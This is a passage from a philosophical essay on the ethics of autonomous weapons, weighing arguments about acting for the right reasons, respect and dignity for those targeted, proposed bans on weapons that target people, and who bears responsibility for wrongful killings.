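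The weak point is that the commander has to assess her own exhaustion, which exhausted people often do badly. Wood and Rebera rely on her honesty and self-knowledge, with institutional rules as a check on snap judgements. An army could do more by deciding before the battle which tasks she may hand over and when somebody else must take command. The basic idea is still good, because a commander who leaves the incoming missiles to software has more attention for the child by the road.

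## Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues argue that an autonomous weapon could not act for the reasons that justify a killing, because it could not act for reasons at all. They would object to it even if engineers overcame every difficulty discussed so far and it always picked the target a good soldier would pick, sparing the surrendering column and the girl with the goats.

The importance of reasons is easiest to see in ordinary life. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, criticises the argument but repeats an example that the argument's proponents had borrowed. One person gives Mary flowers to cheer her up, and another gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous. The first gift is generous and the second is spiteful, though the two acts look the same. Similarly, two soldiers might fire the same shot at the same lawful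 target, one to stop an invasion and the other out of hatred.

### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who decides to kill a person in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states, such as a belief and a desire, or an attitude of treating something as a reason.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such mental states.
4. So it cannot kill for the right reasons, even when it kills the right person.
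5. Other things being equal, it is wrong to leave a decision to kill to something that cannot make it for the right reasons.
6. So, other things being equal, it is wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill.

The first step extends an old idea in just war theory. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, lists right intent among the conditions for going to war, along with just cause, legitimate authority, last resort, probability of success and proportionality. A government that could justify invading its neighbour to stop a massacre, but invades for the oil, has a just cause without the right intent.

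That condition applies to governments, but the argument needs one that applies to soldiers. Dombrovszki denies that traditional just war theory includes such a requirement. But in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Michael Skerker and two of the original authors, Purves and Jenkins, trace it to Augustine and Aquinas, who are central to that tradition and both cared about the state of a soldier's will when he used violence. They also point to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre".

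One could also reply that soldiers act for the state, so their personal motives don't matter. Purves and colleagues answer that a police officer acts for the state too, and people still care why the officer acted. That seems right, though people may care because they are judging the officer rather than the arrest.

### What it is to take something as a reason

According to one theory, a person acts for a reason when a belief and a desire lead to the action. For example, a gunner might fire at a tank because she wants to stop an invasion and believes that destroying the tank will help. Other theories say that the person must take some consideration *as* a reason. For T. M. Scanlon, this roughly means having a belief-like attitude that the consideration counts in favour of the act. A sniper who sees a man bathing takes the man's helplessness as a reason to wait if the sniper judges that it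 counts in favour of waiting.

Mark Schroeder's theory involves a kind of salience. A consideration about how to achieve a person's ends strikes them in a certain way, so that they find themselves thinking about it when they think about the action. An officer planning to attack a truck beside a street market, and wanting to spare the shoppers, might keep thinking of the market's closing time. Purves and colleagues hold that software can have neither Scanlon's attitude nor Schroeder's. Skerker and colleagues add that the mental states involved probably require conscious experience.

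Julia Markovits's account of moral worth connects these theories to ethics. On this account, an action is morally worthy if the person performs it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's shopkeeper fails this test because his motive was profit. Purves and colleagues say they can restate their objection as the claim that an autonomous weapon is morally problematic because it can never perform a morally worthy action.

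Arandjelović rejects the third step, defining a reason as a representation of knowledge, in a brain or an artificial neural network, that moves an agent to act. On this definition, a drone run by a language model would have a reason to hold fire if the sight of raised hands changed its decision. But the definition seems too broad, because a thermostat's temperature reading might also qualify as a reason.

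A better challenge is Semler's point that people can act on a belief without the belief feeling like anything. This makes the third step doubtful for a drone that can describe what counts for and against an attack, but much less doubtful for an ordinary target classifier.

### The racist and the sociopath

The fifth step depends on three imaginary cases. *Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) describes the first, in which a racist soldier fights in a just war of self-defence. He kills scores of enemy soldiers because he hates them, but he always obeys the rules on whom he may attack and how. Purves and colleagues think it would be wrong to deploy him, and that this is probably because he acts for the wrong reasons. The war, the targets and the methods are all acceptable, so only his motive is objectionable.

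Machines don't hate anyone, so this case alone proves little about them. The sociopathic soldier is a closer match. He gets no pleasure from hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against it. When a neighbouring country invades his own, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills many enemy soldiers within the rules. If sending him is troubling, lacking the right reasons seems to be enough to create a moral problem.

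In the third case, a government adopts an official policy of sending racists to fight, and so endorses their motives. This answers the suggestion that a soldier's motives are a private matter. Purves and colleagues make a similar point about sociopaths. Armies cannot screen out every sociopath, and most people accept this as regrettable, but it would be much worse to choose to fight with large numbers of them. Using autonomous weapons would also be a deliberate choice, and they might become the normal way to fight.

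These cases are less convincing than they first appear. Many people would distrust the racist because they expect him to murder prisoners once nobody is watching. He does not do so in the story, but it is hard to keep that expectation from affecting one's intuitions. Arandjelović reports a related objection from Burri, that the sociopath behaves well only because a decent superior restrains him, whereas the imagined machine makes perfect decisions without one.

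Giving the sociopath a rifle that cannot fire an unlawful shot would remove the distrust, and sending him then seems much less troubling. Some unease may remain, but it could arise because he is a person. His indifference is a defect because people expect one another to care about those they kill, which they don't expect of a rifle.

The policy of deploying racists is the weakest comparison, because it insults the people the racists will fight and rewards hatred at home, while a government that buys machines does neither.

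### Machines cannot have the wrong reasons

Skerker and colleagues concede that the objection "cuts both ways", since a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour using machines.

Arandjelović thinks professional soldiers seldom kill for the right reasons, because they have let the state decide whether they go to war. This is too harsh, since a soldier may understand little about the causes of a war and still fire to protect the people behind him. Young (2022) defends a more careful version in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, arguing that weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons are morally preferable even to soldiers who are likely, but not certain, to act for the right ones. If reasons were all that mattered, only ideal soldiers would be better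 than the weapons.

Whether this is true depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose soldiers kill 100 enemy fighters, 80 for the right reasons and 20 out of hatred, and that machines would have killed the same 100 for no reason. Call the extra wrong in a hateful killing *w*, and the extra wrong in a killing for no reason *n*. The soldiers' motives add 20*w* to the wrongs of the war, and the machines' lack of motives would add 100*n*, so the machines are better only if *w* is more than five times *n*. If half the soldiers' killings were hateful, *w* would only have to be more than twice *n*.

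Nobody knows how to measure these quantities, but the example shows that Young's argument depends on how wrong it is to kill for no reason. If it is not wrong at all, then even one hateful killing makes the soldiers worse than the machines. If it is a serious wrong, a few hateful soldiers are not enough to make machines preferable.

### Bad motives and permissible acts

A surgeon who despises a patient may still operate perfectly for the fee. The surgeon has a bad character, but the operation was permissible, and the hospital was right to schedule it. By the same reasoning, the racist soldier may be a bad man who does something permissible.

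The example of Mary's flowers shows that a motive can make an action better or worse, but not that it can make an action forbidden, so it doesn't answer this objection. Michael Slote holds the much stronger view that an act is right only if its motive is virtuous. On that view, someone who repays a debt only for fear of being sued does wrong by repaying it, which is hard to believe.

Purves and colleagues do not need a claim as strong as Slote's, because they claim only that there is a moral reason against such killings. But Markovits's account does not quite provide one, because an action without moral worth need not be bad. A crash barrier that stops a car from going over a cliff does nothing morally worthy, and nobody counts this against it. Burri similarly argues that a requirement of moral worth does not apply to something that cannot have reasons.

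The best answer is that killing, unlike catching a car, needs a justification, and that somebody should be acting on that justification when someone is killed. This is plausible, but the person acting on it could be the officer who launched the weapon.

### Whether the commander can supply the reasons

Dombrovszki thinks it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention, because the chain of command makes commanders responsible instead of their soldiers. This overstates the difference between them, since soldiers who obey plainly criminal orders are responsible too. But the commander's reasons could still matter, even if they aren't the only ones that do. Leveringhaus holds in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* that the weapons carry out their programmers' decisions, which supports a similar idea.

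In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard (2018) argues that an autonomous weapon is either a human institution in physical form or a genuine agent. If it is an institution, the decisions presumably belong to people, who can have reasons. If it is an agent, it is responsible for its own decisions. Purves and colleagues seem to need a machine that makes real decisions without being responsible for them, which Robillard considers incoherent.

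The dilemma can be avoided. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, points out that a machine can replace a human decision-maker without deciding anything as a human would. The objection then becomes that no person has a reason for attacking this target. Skerker and colleagues explain that the same objection does not apply to guns, because when a soldier fires a gun at an enemy, the soldier is the one who targets him.

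Suppose an officer launches a munition over a valley because destroying an armoured brigade there will stop an invasion. An hour later, the munition destroys one of the brigade's trucks. The officer did not choose that truck, but the reason for the launch applies to it. An artillery officer who shelled the valley would have had no more specific reason for destroying it. If the truck's crew had been trying to surrender, the reason would no longer have applied, but with an ordinary munition nobody would have noticed.

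The perfect machine would have detected the surrender, or at least held its fire. Its commander could therefore have a reason that applies to every killing, which is that the machine attacks only those whom a good soldier would attack for good reasons. This reason is second-hand, but people often act on second-hand reasons, as when a patient takes a pill because a doctor knows why it works.

Purves and colleagues could reply that sending the sociopath still seems wrong, even though the commander has good reasons. But if people are troubled by the sociopath's own character, this reply doesn't carry over to a machine. The commander's reasons answer most of the objection, at least for a machine this good. But they can't ensure that anyone considers the particular person who dies, and whether that person is owed such consideration is a question about respect.

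### Mines that spare children

Landmines and missiles don't have reasons either. With a missile aimed at a bunker, a person chose the target and had reasons for the choice. Mines are harder to explain because nobody chooses who steps on one.

Purves and colleagues answer that an ordinary mine does not choose whom to kill. They accept that a "smart" mine, which could tell soldiers from civilians, would therefore face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not. They still think the smart mine would be better in another way, because ordinary mines kill civilians indiscriminately.

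This is consistent, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose a mine explodes under any footstep. One engineer adjusts it to ignore anyone under 40 kilograms, which spares small children. Another adds a sensor that detects rifles, and a third adds a camera and a classifier. Each change spares more people who should not be killed, yet on this view the mine at some point starts to "choose" and acquires a new moral defect. It is hard to say when this happens or why it should count against the mine.

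A simpler view would be that nobody has a reason for killing the particular person who steps on any of these mines. The objection would then apply to ordinary mines too, which seems acceptable because they already have a terrible reputation. The smart mine would also no longer look worse than the crude one in any respect.

### Driverless cars

A driverless car may one day have to choose between hitting a cyclist and hitting a pedestrian and, like an autonomous weapon, it could not act for the right reasons. Most people don't think this is reason enough to ban the cars. Purves and colleagues wanted an argument that applied specifically to weapons, so this comparison is awkward for them.

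Purves and colleagues reply that driverless cars have a peaceful purpose and would rarely make lethal choices, whereas autonomous weapons would make them all the time because they are built to kill. If these differences are not enough, Purves and colleagues are willing to extend their objection to cars. They think any artificial intelligence should have to meet a high bar before it makes life-and-death decisions, and that perhaps none could.

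Dombrovszki argues that the difference in frequency is slight, because enemy combatants are legitimate targets and only accidental deaths of non-combatants should count. But the objection is about killing legitimate targets for no reason, so every combatant the weapon kills counts. Dombrovszki gives a better reply about purpose, arguing that an army in a just war may use autonomous weapons to protect civilians and bring peace sooner, which is also a good purpose.

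A sniper can deliberate for much longer than a driver about to crash, and this difference supports Purves and colleagues better than either of their own replies. A human driver with half a second to avoid a crash usually swerves by reflex, so little reasoning is lost when software does the steering. A sniper may watch a man for an hour before deciding whether to shoot him. If it matters that people kill for the right reasons, replacing the sniper loses much more than replacing the driver. This reason for objecting to autonomous weapons would not apply to some of them, such as a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile.

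### How much the objection weighs

Purves and colleagues' objection to autonomous weapons, like Leveringhaus's, is pro tanto, so stronger reasons can outweigh it and using the weapons is not always wrong. Such reasons might exist if the weapons were morally much better than soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes. Even then, the objection would still count against using them. Where nothing outweighs it, using the weapons could be wrong overall.

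Madock overlooks this in trying to reduce the argument to absurdity. Madock imagines nations agreeing to fight a war only with machines, in a zone without civilians, like a duel between champions. If using autonomous weapons is impermissible, Madock argues, then so is this war, though it harms nobody. But an objection that other reasons can outweigh does not forbid such a war, and it does not even apply here, because no machine decides to kill a person.

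Protecting soldiers' lives could help outweigh the objection. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) argues that states must use autonomous weapons once these obey the laws of war as well as systems with a human in the loop do on average. This would spare soldiers unnecessary danger, psychological harm and the risk of doing wrong. Purves and colleagues find a similar argument about soldiers' safety compelling. They are less impressed by the fact that machines cannot suffer over moral dilemmas, and think society should instead take more care to choose soldiers who can make such decisions. Better selection would help, but even well-chosen soldiers can be traumatised.

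Suppose an attack will kill 50 enemy soldiers whether people or machines carry it out, but ten of the attackers will die if the army sends people. It would be very hard to tell ten families that their relatives had died so that the enemy could be killed for the right reasons. The targets might not want the army to send people either. If an enemy soldier had to choose between a 10% chance of being killed by a machine and an 11% chance of being killed by conscientious soldiers, he would probably choose the machine.

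This suggests that the objection is fairly weak and that saving even a few lives would outweigh it. The objection matters most where a machine would save nobody. For example, replacing the pilots of remotely controlled drones with equally accurate software might save an army money and let it react faster, but it wouldn't make the pilots safer, because they already work thousands of miles from danger.

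## What is owed to the person targeted

Soldiers may usually kill enemy soldiers who are asleep or retreating, without warning and with weapons that leave them to burn or bleed to death. Even so, they seem to owe these enemies respect. Nobody may mutilate an enemy's corpse, and since a corpse cannot suffer, respect seems the best explanation of this rule. Some critics of autonomous weapons think that killing by machine is disrespectful in a similar way, even if the machine attacks only lawful targets and its commander has excellent reasons.

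### An interpersonal relationship with the enemy

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) develops this idea from Nagel's "War and Massacre". Nagel held that whatever one person intentionally does to another should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation", and that the other person should be able to recognise this attitude as directed at him. Sparrow calls this an interpersonal relationship and thinks it must exist even between enemies.

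Shooting someone can be part of such a relationship, though it isn't obvious how. Suppose a sniper sees a man with a rifle creeping towards her comrades. She shoots him because he is a combatant, and would not have done so if he had been a farmer or had thrown the rifle away. She has treated him as someone who could have had a right not to be shot. An army that starves a city to make its garrison surrender doesn't treat the inhabitants this way, because it uses their hunger to pressure someone else.

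On this view, the rule of distinction reduces the number of deaths, and applying it to someone also acknowledges that he is a person with moral status. Sparrow argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon, however accurate, lacks this acknowledgement because in some sense no one decides whether the target should live or die.

Skerker and colleagues object that Nagel cared mainly about why the target is attacked. An attacker respects a man by attacking him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnicity or for being in a certain area. A sophisticated weapon could make that distinction by attacking only armed people. This is a fair point, though the passage about attitudes suggests that Nagel also cared about the attacker, and a machine has no attitude to anyone. Nagel wrote in 1972 and presumably assumed that a person would choose the targets.

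### Who does the killing

Sparrow recognises that the argument works best if the robot itself is the killer, because a robot that isn't a moral agent cannot have an interpersonal relationship with anyone. But if the robot is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and the officer may have the right relationship with the people killed.

The officer who deploys an autonomous weapon doesn't know who its targets are, but this is common in war. Someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who is there. When someone lays a landmine, nothing has yet determined who it will kill. If respect for the person targeted is possible with these weapons, it should be possible with an autonomous one. Sparrow adds that the comparison may instead make people more uncomfortable about missiles and mines.

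An attack in Ukraine seems to fit the description of the robot as a tool. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The word "we" suggests that people did the killing and used the drones to do it. The remark shows very little respect for whoever was in the field, but a gunner could say the same about an artillery barrage.

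Sparrow has some reservations about calling the robot a tool. The more its makers praise its ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out the commander's intention. A machine might have enough agency to come between the commander and the target without being a moral agent.

This is possible, but the argument at its strongest then applies only to a narrow range of machines, between simple weapons and full moral agents. A simple weapon has too little agency to be the killer, while a full moral agent could recognise the target as a person and so have its own relationship with him. Sparrow accepts that at least some of the weapons under development probably have no agency at all.

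### Vermin, corpses and convention

For weapons that are only tools, Sparrow relies on convention. Burning a body may honour the dead in one country and be an outrage in another, but the duty to respect the dead exists in both. Sparrow thinks most people see sending a robot to kill someone as treating him like vermin, and cites an opinion survey that found strong hostility to the idea. As long as people see it that way, an officer who sends the robot expresses contempt, whatever the officer privately feels.

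Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a man dies in the same way whether a Hellfire missile comes from an autonomous aircraft, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter. Sparrow answers that if the robot is the officer's means of killing, the means is the whole system and not just the missile. This answer is partly convincing, because the way someone uses a weapon can be insulting even if the wound is the same.

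A more serious weakness of the appeal to convention is that some conventions about degrading deaths deserve no weight. In the Book of Judges, a woman drops a millstone on Abimelech's head, and he orders his armour-bearer to finish him off so that nobody can say a woman killed him. He no doubt felt humiliated, but nobody thinks the women of the city owed it to him to leave the fighting to men. A convention against autonomous weapons might also result in more deaths, whereas an army gives up almost nothing by following a convention against mutilating corpses.

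Conventions also change. Sparrow acknowledges that public revulsion might fade as the weapons become familiar, as it did with artillery and submarines, and that this argument would then no longer hold. An army could therefore make its robots acceptable by using them until people got used to them. Sparrow suspects that outrage will grow instead, because people will want to preserve a distinction between humans and robots.

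The disrespect that Sparrow describes could be real even though it depends on convention, as insults do. A word can be deeply offensive in one decade and harmless in another, and it is still wrong to use it while it offends. But this disrespect seems too slight to justify letting more people die.

### A right that soldiers give only to other people

Skerker and colleagues try to find a firmer basis for the objection by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all. They accept a traditional doctrine called the moral equality of combatants. It holds that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to attack each other, whichever side is right about the war. They explain it as a kind of contract:

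1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, because these protect other people's rights.
2. Supporting an institution involves giving up some rights against its staff so that they can do their jobs. This is why a police officer who makes a proper arrest does not wrong the suspect, even if the suspect is a tourist.
3. Soldiers therefore give up their right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war. They gain permission to attack those soldiers in return.
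4. Only a being that can have duties can receive such a permission.
5. An autonomous weapon cannot have duties, because it cannot appreciate the value of human life.
6. A soldier who has the permission cannot pass it on to something that could not have received it directly.
7. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon to kill enemy soldiers wrongs them.

The third step does not mean that soldiers give up their right to life altogether. If they did, anyone could kill them without wronging them. But a bandit who shoots a soldier wrongs him, and so does an enemy who makes him suffer needlessly.

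The fifth step depends on how people come to value each other's lives. An adult knows that he will die, has put effort into projects that might fail, and can see that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. Skerker and colleagues doubt that a machine could feel anything, let alone fear death or enjoy life. It might follow moral rules perfectly, but it could not see that they differ in kind from rules for matching shirts and ties. They think it is worse off in this respect than a sociopath, who at least values his own life. Semler would reply that a being could know why death is bad for people without feeling anything.

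Skerker and colleagues support the sixth step with two examples. A tax accountant may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm, and an executive may not hand over a business negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

If the argument works, greater accuracy would not overcome it, because even an autonomous weapon that attacked only enemy soldiers would be attacking people who had never given up their right not to be attacked that way. A wounded soldier has no reason to resent an enemy rifleman who shot him within the rules, but he could reasonably resent an officer who had sent a robot. The argument also distinguishes autonomous weapons from long-range missiles. A missile officer on a submarine never sees the victims, but she chooses the target and can understand the seriousness of that choice.

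Skerker and colleagues extend the argument to civilians, who accept some risk from attacks on military targets so that their own army can defend them. Civilians accept this risk only from people who understand the value of civilian lives and will be reluctant to endanger them. On this view, an officer's attack and a machine's attack are morally different even if they kill the same number of civilians.

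### Whether soldiers made such a contract

Army recruits sign no agreement with the enemy, and Skerker and colleagues say only that soldiers can be modelled as having given up the right. Their account covers volunteers. They believe conscripts are bound too but don't give the argument, which is a large omission because many wars depend on conscripts. They say their aim is to explain why people find the weapons grotesque, not to convince sceptics about the contract. One of the three admits to not finding death by robot worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

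Many philosophers reject the moral equality of combatants. These "revisionists" argue that a soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life. The invaders wrong him whether they use rifles or robots. The invaders have lost their right not to be attacked because they threaten innocent people, not because they agreed to anything, so no contract stops the defenders from using robots. If the revisionists are right, the argument fails for both sides.

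Even if a contract is a good model, its terms are open to dispute. Skerker and colleagues justify the rules of war partly by their benefits to soldiers on both sides. For example, the principle of necessity lets soldiers attack when they need to and protects them from gratuitous violence. If machines recognised surrender much more reliably than frightened soldiers did, soldiers who had to agree on the rules before a war might well allow the machines. Their permission would then go to the officer who uses the machine, and the machine wouldn't need its own.

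Skerker and colleagues answer that the officer would not be the one doing the targeting. But a client who objects to her accountant sending her papers to another firm may not mind if he runs them through tax software. Skerker and colleagues treat the weapon like the other firm, even though the firm consists of people and, on their account, the weapon is not a moral agent.

*Moral Agency and Autonomous Weapons* considers a version of this objection. The objection is that a weapon too simple to follow the rules of war is only a means by which people kill. If a weapon can follow them, perhaps it is a moral agent, and soldiers could waive their right not to be killed by it. The paper accepts the point about simple weapons, but replies that a sophisticated weapon could follow the rules better than people do just by making fewer factual mistakes and reacting faster, without understanding why killing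 is serious.

This reply shows that a machine can be accurate without being a moral agent, but it does not show that such a machine is more than a tool. The concession also matters a great deal because it probably covers most of the weapons armies now have. A loitering munition that matches shapes to a target profile, for example, does not seem sophisticated enough for the argument to apply.

### Dignity and the need for an independent reason

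Diplomats and campaigners more often say that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (Lim, 2019) gives several examples. Germany told a UN meeting in 2014 that even in war, people must not become "simple objects of machine action". The legal scholar Christof Heyns argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of killing, so a human should decide afresh each time. The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro holds that people have a moral duty to review every use of lethal force, even if machines become measurably better at it.

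Skerker and colleagues report that Asaro also compares the decision to kill with a trial. Due process includes the right to question a rule and appeal to human understanding. The comparison is loose, since a soldier in a trench gets no hearing before someone shoots him. But surrender does resemble an appeal, because a man who raises his hands is asking someone to stop seeing him as a target.

In a 2018 report on ethics, the Red Cross considered the loss of dignity alongside the loss of human agency and the spreading of moral responsibility among many people. It suggested that together these concerns might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and might even limit those that target objects.

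Lim sets out the argument from dignity in its simplest form:

1. If an autonomous weapon kills someone, it kills them disrespectfully.
2. Killing someone disrespectfully is wrong.
3. So it is wrong for an autonomous weapon to kill someone.

The first premise assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. Lim quotes Michael Horowitz, who asks why an instant death from a machine's bullet must be worse than being bludgeoned or set on fire. Saying that only humans should kill humans doesn't help unless something about human killers makes their killing more respectful.

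One possible answer is that the person targeted is owed a killer who feels the gravity of the act. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argue that robots have no notion of sacrifice and cannot realise how terrible it is to kill the wrong person. Lim replies that some soldiers may not have the relevant emotions either, and that hardly any have time for them during combat. If a respectful killing requires the killer to feel its gravity at the time, many killings by soldiers are also disrespectful.

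Emotions can also cause wrongful deaths. In 2007, an American helicopter gunner in Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun, and 11 unarmed people died. Lim cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who suggests that the gunner's feelings may have made the camera look threatening. This is only one possible explanation, but it is a reason to doubt that emotion generally protects the people targeted.

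Lim's other main reply, that machines might one day have emotions, is weaker. It does not defend weapons without emotions, and an army that built a weapon with them would face Zárdai's objection to creating such a being for war.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher goes further than Lim and argues that victims' dignity cannot depend on whether a person or a robot drops the bomb, because victims don't care which it is. Lim is rightly unconvinced, since people can be humiliated without feeling humiliated. In the film *The Truman Show*, producers turn a man's whole life into a television programme without his knowledge, and they are humiliating him even while he is unaware of it.

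Lim's challenge succeeds against the bare assertion and against the appeal to emotion. A defender of dignity could instead argue that a human killer can see a reason to stop, even if she feels nothing, and can answer for not stopping. This better explains what the target loses. But it makes the argument from dignity very similar to the objections about judgement, reasons and responsibility, and it is unclear what "dignity" adds to them.

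### Shells, bombs and choosing the lesser threat

Suppose an infantry company is hiding in a wood. An artillery battery that cannot see them fires 200 shells into the trees and kills 30 people, including a woodcutter and two soldiers who were trying to surrender. Autonomous munitions might instead attack only people with rifles who had not raised their hands, and kill the other 27.

If respect means attacking people for what they are doing and not for where they are, the munitions do better than the gunners. Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross's weapons unit, complains that autonomous weapons aimed at people reduce them to data, according to HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. That is a fair description of a target profile, but the gunners had even less data about the people in the wood, and the woodcutter would have been better off if they had had more.

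Unlike shells, the munitions seek out people and can follow them if they run, which is probably more frightening. But a drone with a human pilot can do this too, so this is not an objection to autonomy in particular. It is hard to see how shelling or high-altitude bombing respects dignity any better than an accurate autonomous weapon does. Someone who objects to the weapon on grounds of dignity should probably be more troubled by artillery than most people are.

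One could also leave the choice to the people at risk. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, which were much more destructive. A similar argument could favour autonomous weapons. Sparrow replies that such consent is practically coerced, since the attacker tells people it will risk their lives with either robots or soldiers.

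That is right about consent, because preferring the lesser of two threats does not give anyone permission to carry it out. But the preference still matters, because an army that is going to attack anyway would show people little respect by choosing the method they fear more.

### Whether a machine can violate a right

Some philosophers use the term "autonomised harming" for cases in which an algorithm decides whether to harm someone and whom to harm. If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake, it is unclear whether anybody has violated his right not to be killed. That right normally corresponds to other people's duty not to kill him, but the weapon has no duties to breach.

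If an autonomous weapon kills a farmer, his death could count as bad luck, as if lightning had struck him. But his family might reasonably expect an apology and compensation, which nobody owes them for lightning. Judith Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent, so on her view the weapon could violate the farmer's rights. Jeff McMahan objects that a falling boulder or a charging tiger is under no moral constraint, so it cannot violate anyone's rights. Engineers could program the weapon to act as though it had duties, which might save many farmers but would not give it any duties.

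The simplest solution is that the farmer holds his right against the people who built and launched the weapon. They had a duty not to expose him to an unjustified risk. If they neglected that duty, they violated his right, even though none of them chose him as a target. If they took every reasonable care, it is harder to say who should answer for his death, but his family may still have a claim to compensation.

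Sparrow thinks low error rates are not enough to meet this duty. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow argues that sending a machine that will predictably make such mistakes is defensible only if the number of deaths is all that matters. But armies also send young soldiers who will predictably make mistakes. Sparrow answers that each soldier could have behaved perfectly, so it is reasonable to demand this of them. That helps explain why people blame soldiers, but the demand alone doesn't make the farmer any safer.

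A machine also cannot be reluctant to kill its victims. An officer who finds it easy to accept five civilian deaths has failed to understand what she is doing, even if the attack is justified. That lack of reluctance hardly matters when a machine sorts recycling, but many people would want a judge to find sentencing difficult. Reluctance can also help the people at risk, because an officer who hates the decision may look harder for an alternative. She could feel the same reluctance when she sets the limits for an autonomous weapon, though she would be thinking about civilians in general rather than five particular people.

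### The case for banning weapons that target people

On December 3, 2026, twelve days after the Geneva talks ended, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The title refers to an "urgent need to revisit" such a ban. Government experts had left the ban out of the report they adopted by consensus in September, according to *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국* (2026) in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews.

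The Red Cross has for years proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes these as weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons directly as opposed to against objects". Most autonomous weapons that attack objects would remain legal, with limits on their targets and on where and for how long an army could use them.

Some reasons for the ban concern respect. According to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, the Holy See told the November conference that machines calculate, whereas moral judgement involves recognising others as persons. It added that obeying the laws of war does not settle whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all.

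Other reasons are more practical. HeadTopics reports that Gisel warned a soldier may surrender or be wounded after the weapon is activated but before it fires. In a working paper for the August talks, the ICRC (2026) said such weapons might violate the rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids an army to refuse to take prisoners. It also expected the weapons to spread to police work, where officers may use force only as a last resort.

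Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, argues that banning autonomous weapons would be the most effective way for states to keep them out of unauthorised hands, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, fears that the people least able to make these weapons or defend themselves against them will suffer most.

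The obvious objection is that people are often inside the objects. A munition that destroys a tank will probably kill its crew, and it is hard to see why their dignity should count for less than that of the infantry beside them. The Holy See is more consistent, since it would also ban weapons that are likely to cause accidental casualties, but this ban could cover many weapons that attack only vehicles or buildings.

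The distinction between people and objects is easier to defend on practical grounds. A tank's appearance doesn't depend on its crew's intentions, but whether a person is a legitimate target can depend on what that person is doing. Sparrow notes that in many conflict zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that an unconscious soldier can look just like one lying in ambush. A weapon that attacks only tanks and radar stations is also of little use against a crowd of protesters. The ban would therefore remove the weapons most likely to kill the wrong people or be useful to a dictator, while armies could keep using autonomous systems against missiles, ships and radar.

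The ban would also prohibit a future weapon that targeted soldiers more accurately than human soldiers could. Supporters have to accept that more people might die as a result. Their best defence is that a treaty has to cover every army, including those that would copy the weapon and remove its restraints. The ICRC (2026) points out in a position paper that states have banned a weapon early in the past, when they prohibited blinding lasers before armies had widely developed or used them.

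A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave some of the danger in place even if every army obeyed it. Article 36's briefing *Targeting people* (2019) argues for such a ban but stresses that it would not be sufficient by itself. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was searching for objects such as propane tanks, so the ban would probably not have applied to it.

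## Who is morally responsible for a wrongful killing

The three people who died in Zaporizhzhia were Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48). The drone's operators had not aimed at any of them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the operators chose a category of target rather than a victim, and asks who intended the deaths.

Probably nobody intended the killing, but people can be to blame for deaths they did not intend. If a man burns down his shop for the insurance money and kills a tenant asleep upstairs, he can't excuse himself by saying he only meant to burn the shop. Whoever sent an experimental drone to blow up propane tanks in a city also took an obvious risk with other people's lives. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) adds that treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely to be a war crime.

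Moffett calls this the first reported use of a lethal autonomous weapon against civilians. In an interview in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow is not sure that the drone was fully autonomous, because people chose both the type of target and the gas station. Sparrow adds that weapons such as Israel's radar-hunting Harpy have long had this ability. If Sparrow's description is right, the operators are responsible in much the same way as gunners who shell a gas station and hit the building next door.

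Blame is harder to assign when an amoral weapon kills the wrong people even though everyone who built, tested and launched it seems to have acted reasonably. Either one of those people is to blame after all, or nobody is.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a careful truck driver hits and kills a child who runs out from behind a parked van. The driver caused the death and has to answer for it, by stopping, telling the police what happened and perhaps facing the child's parents. But she doesn't deserve blame, because nobody could have driven better. Her insurer might still owe the family money.

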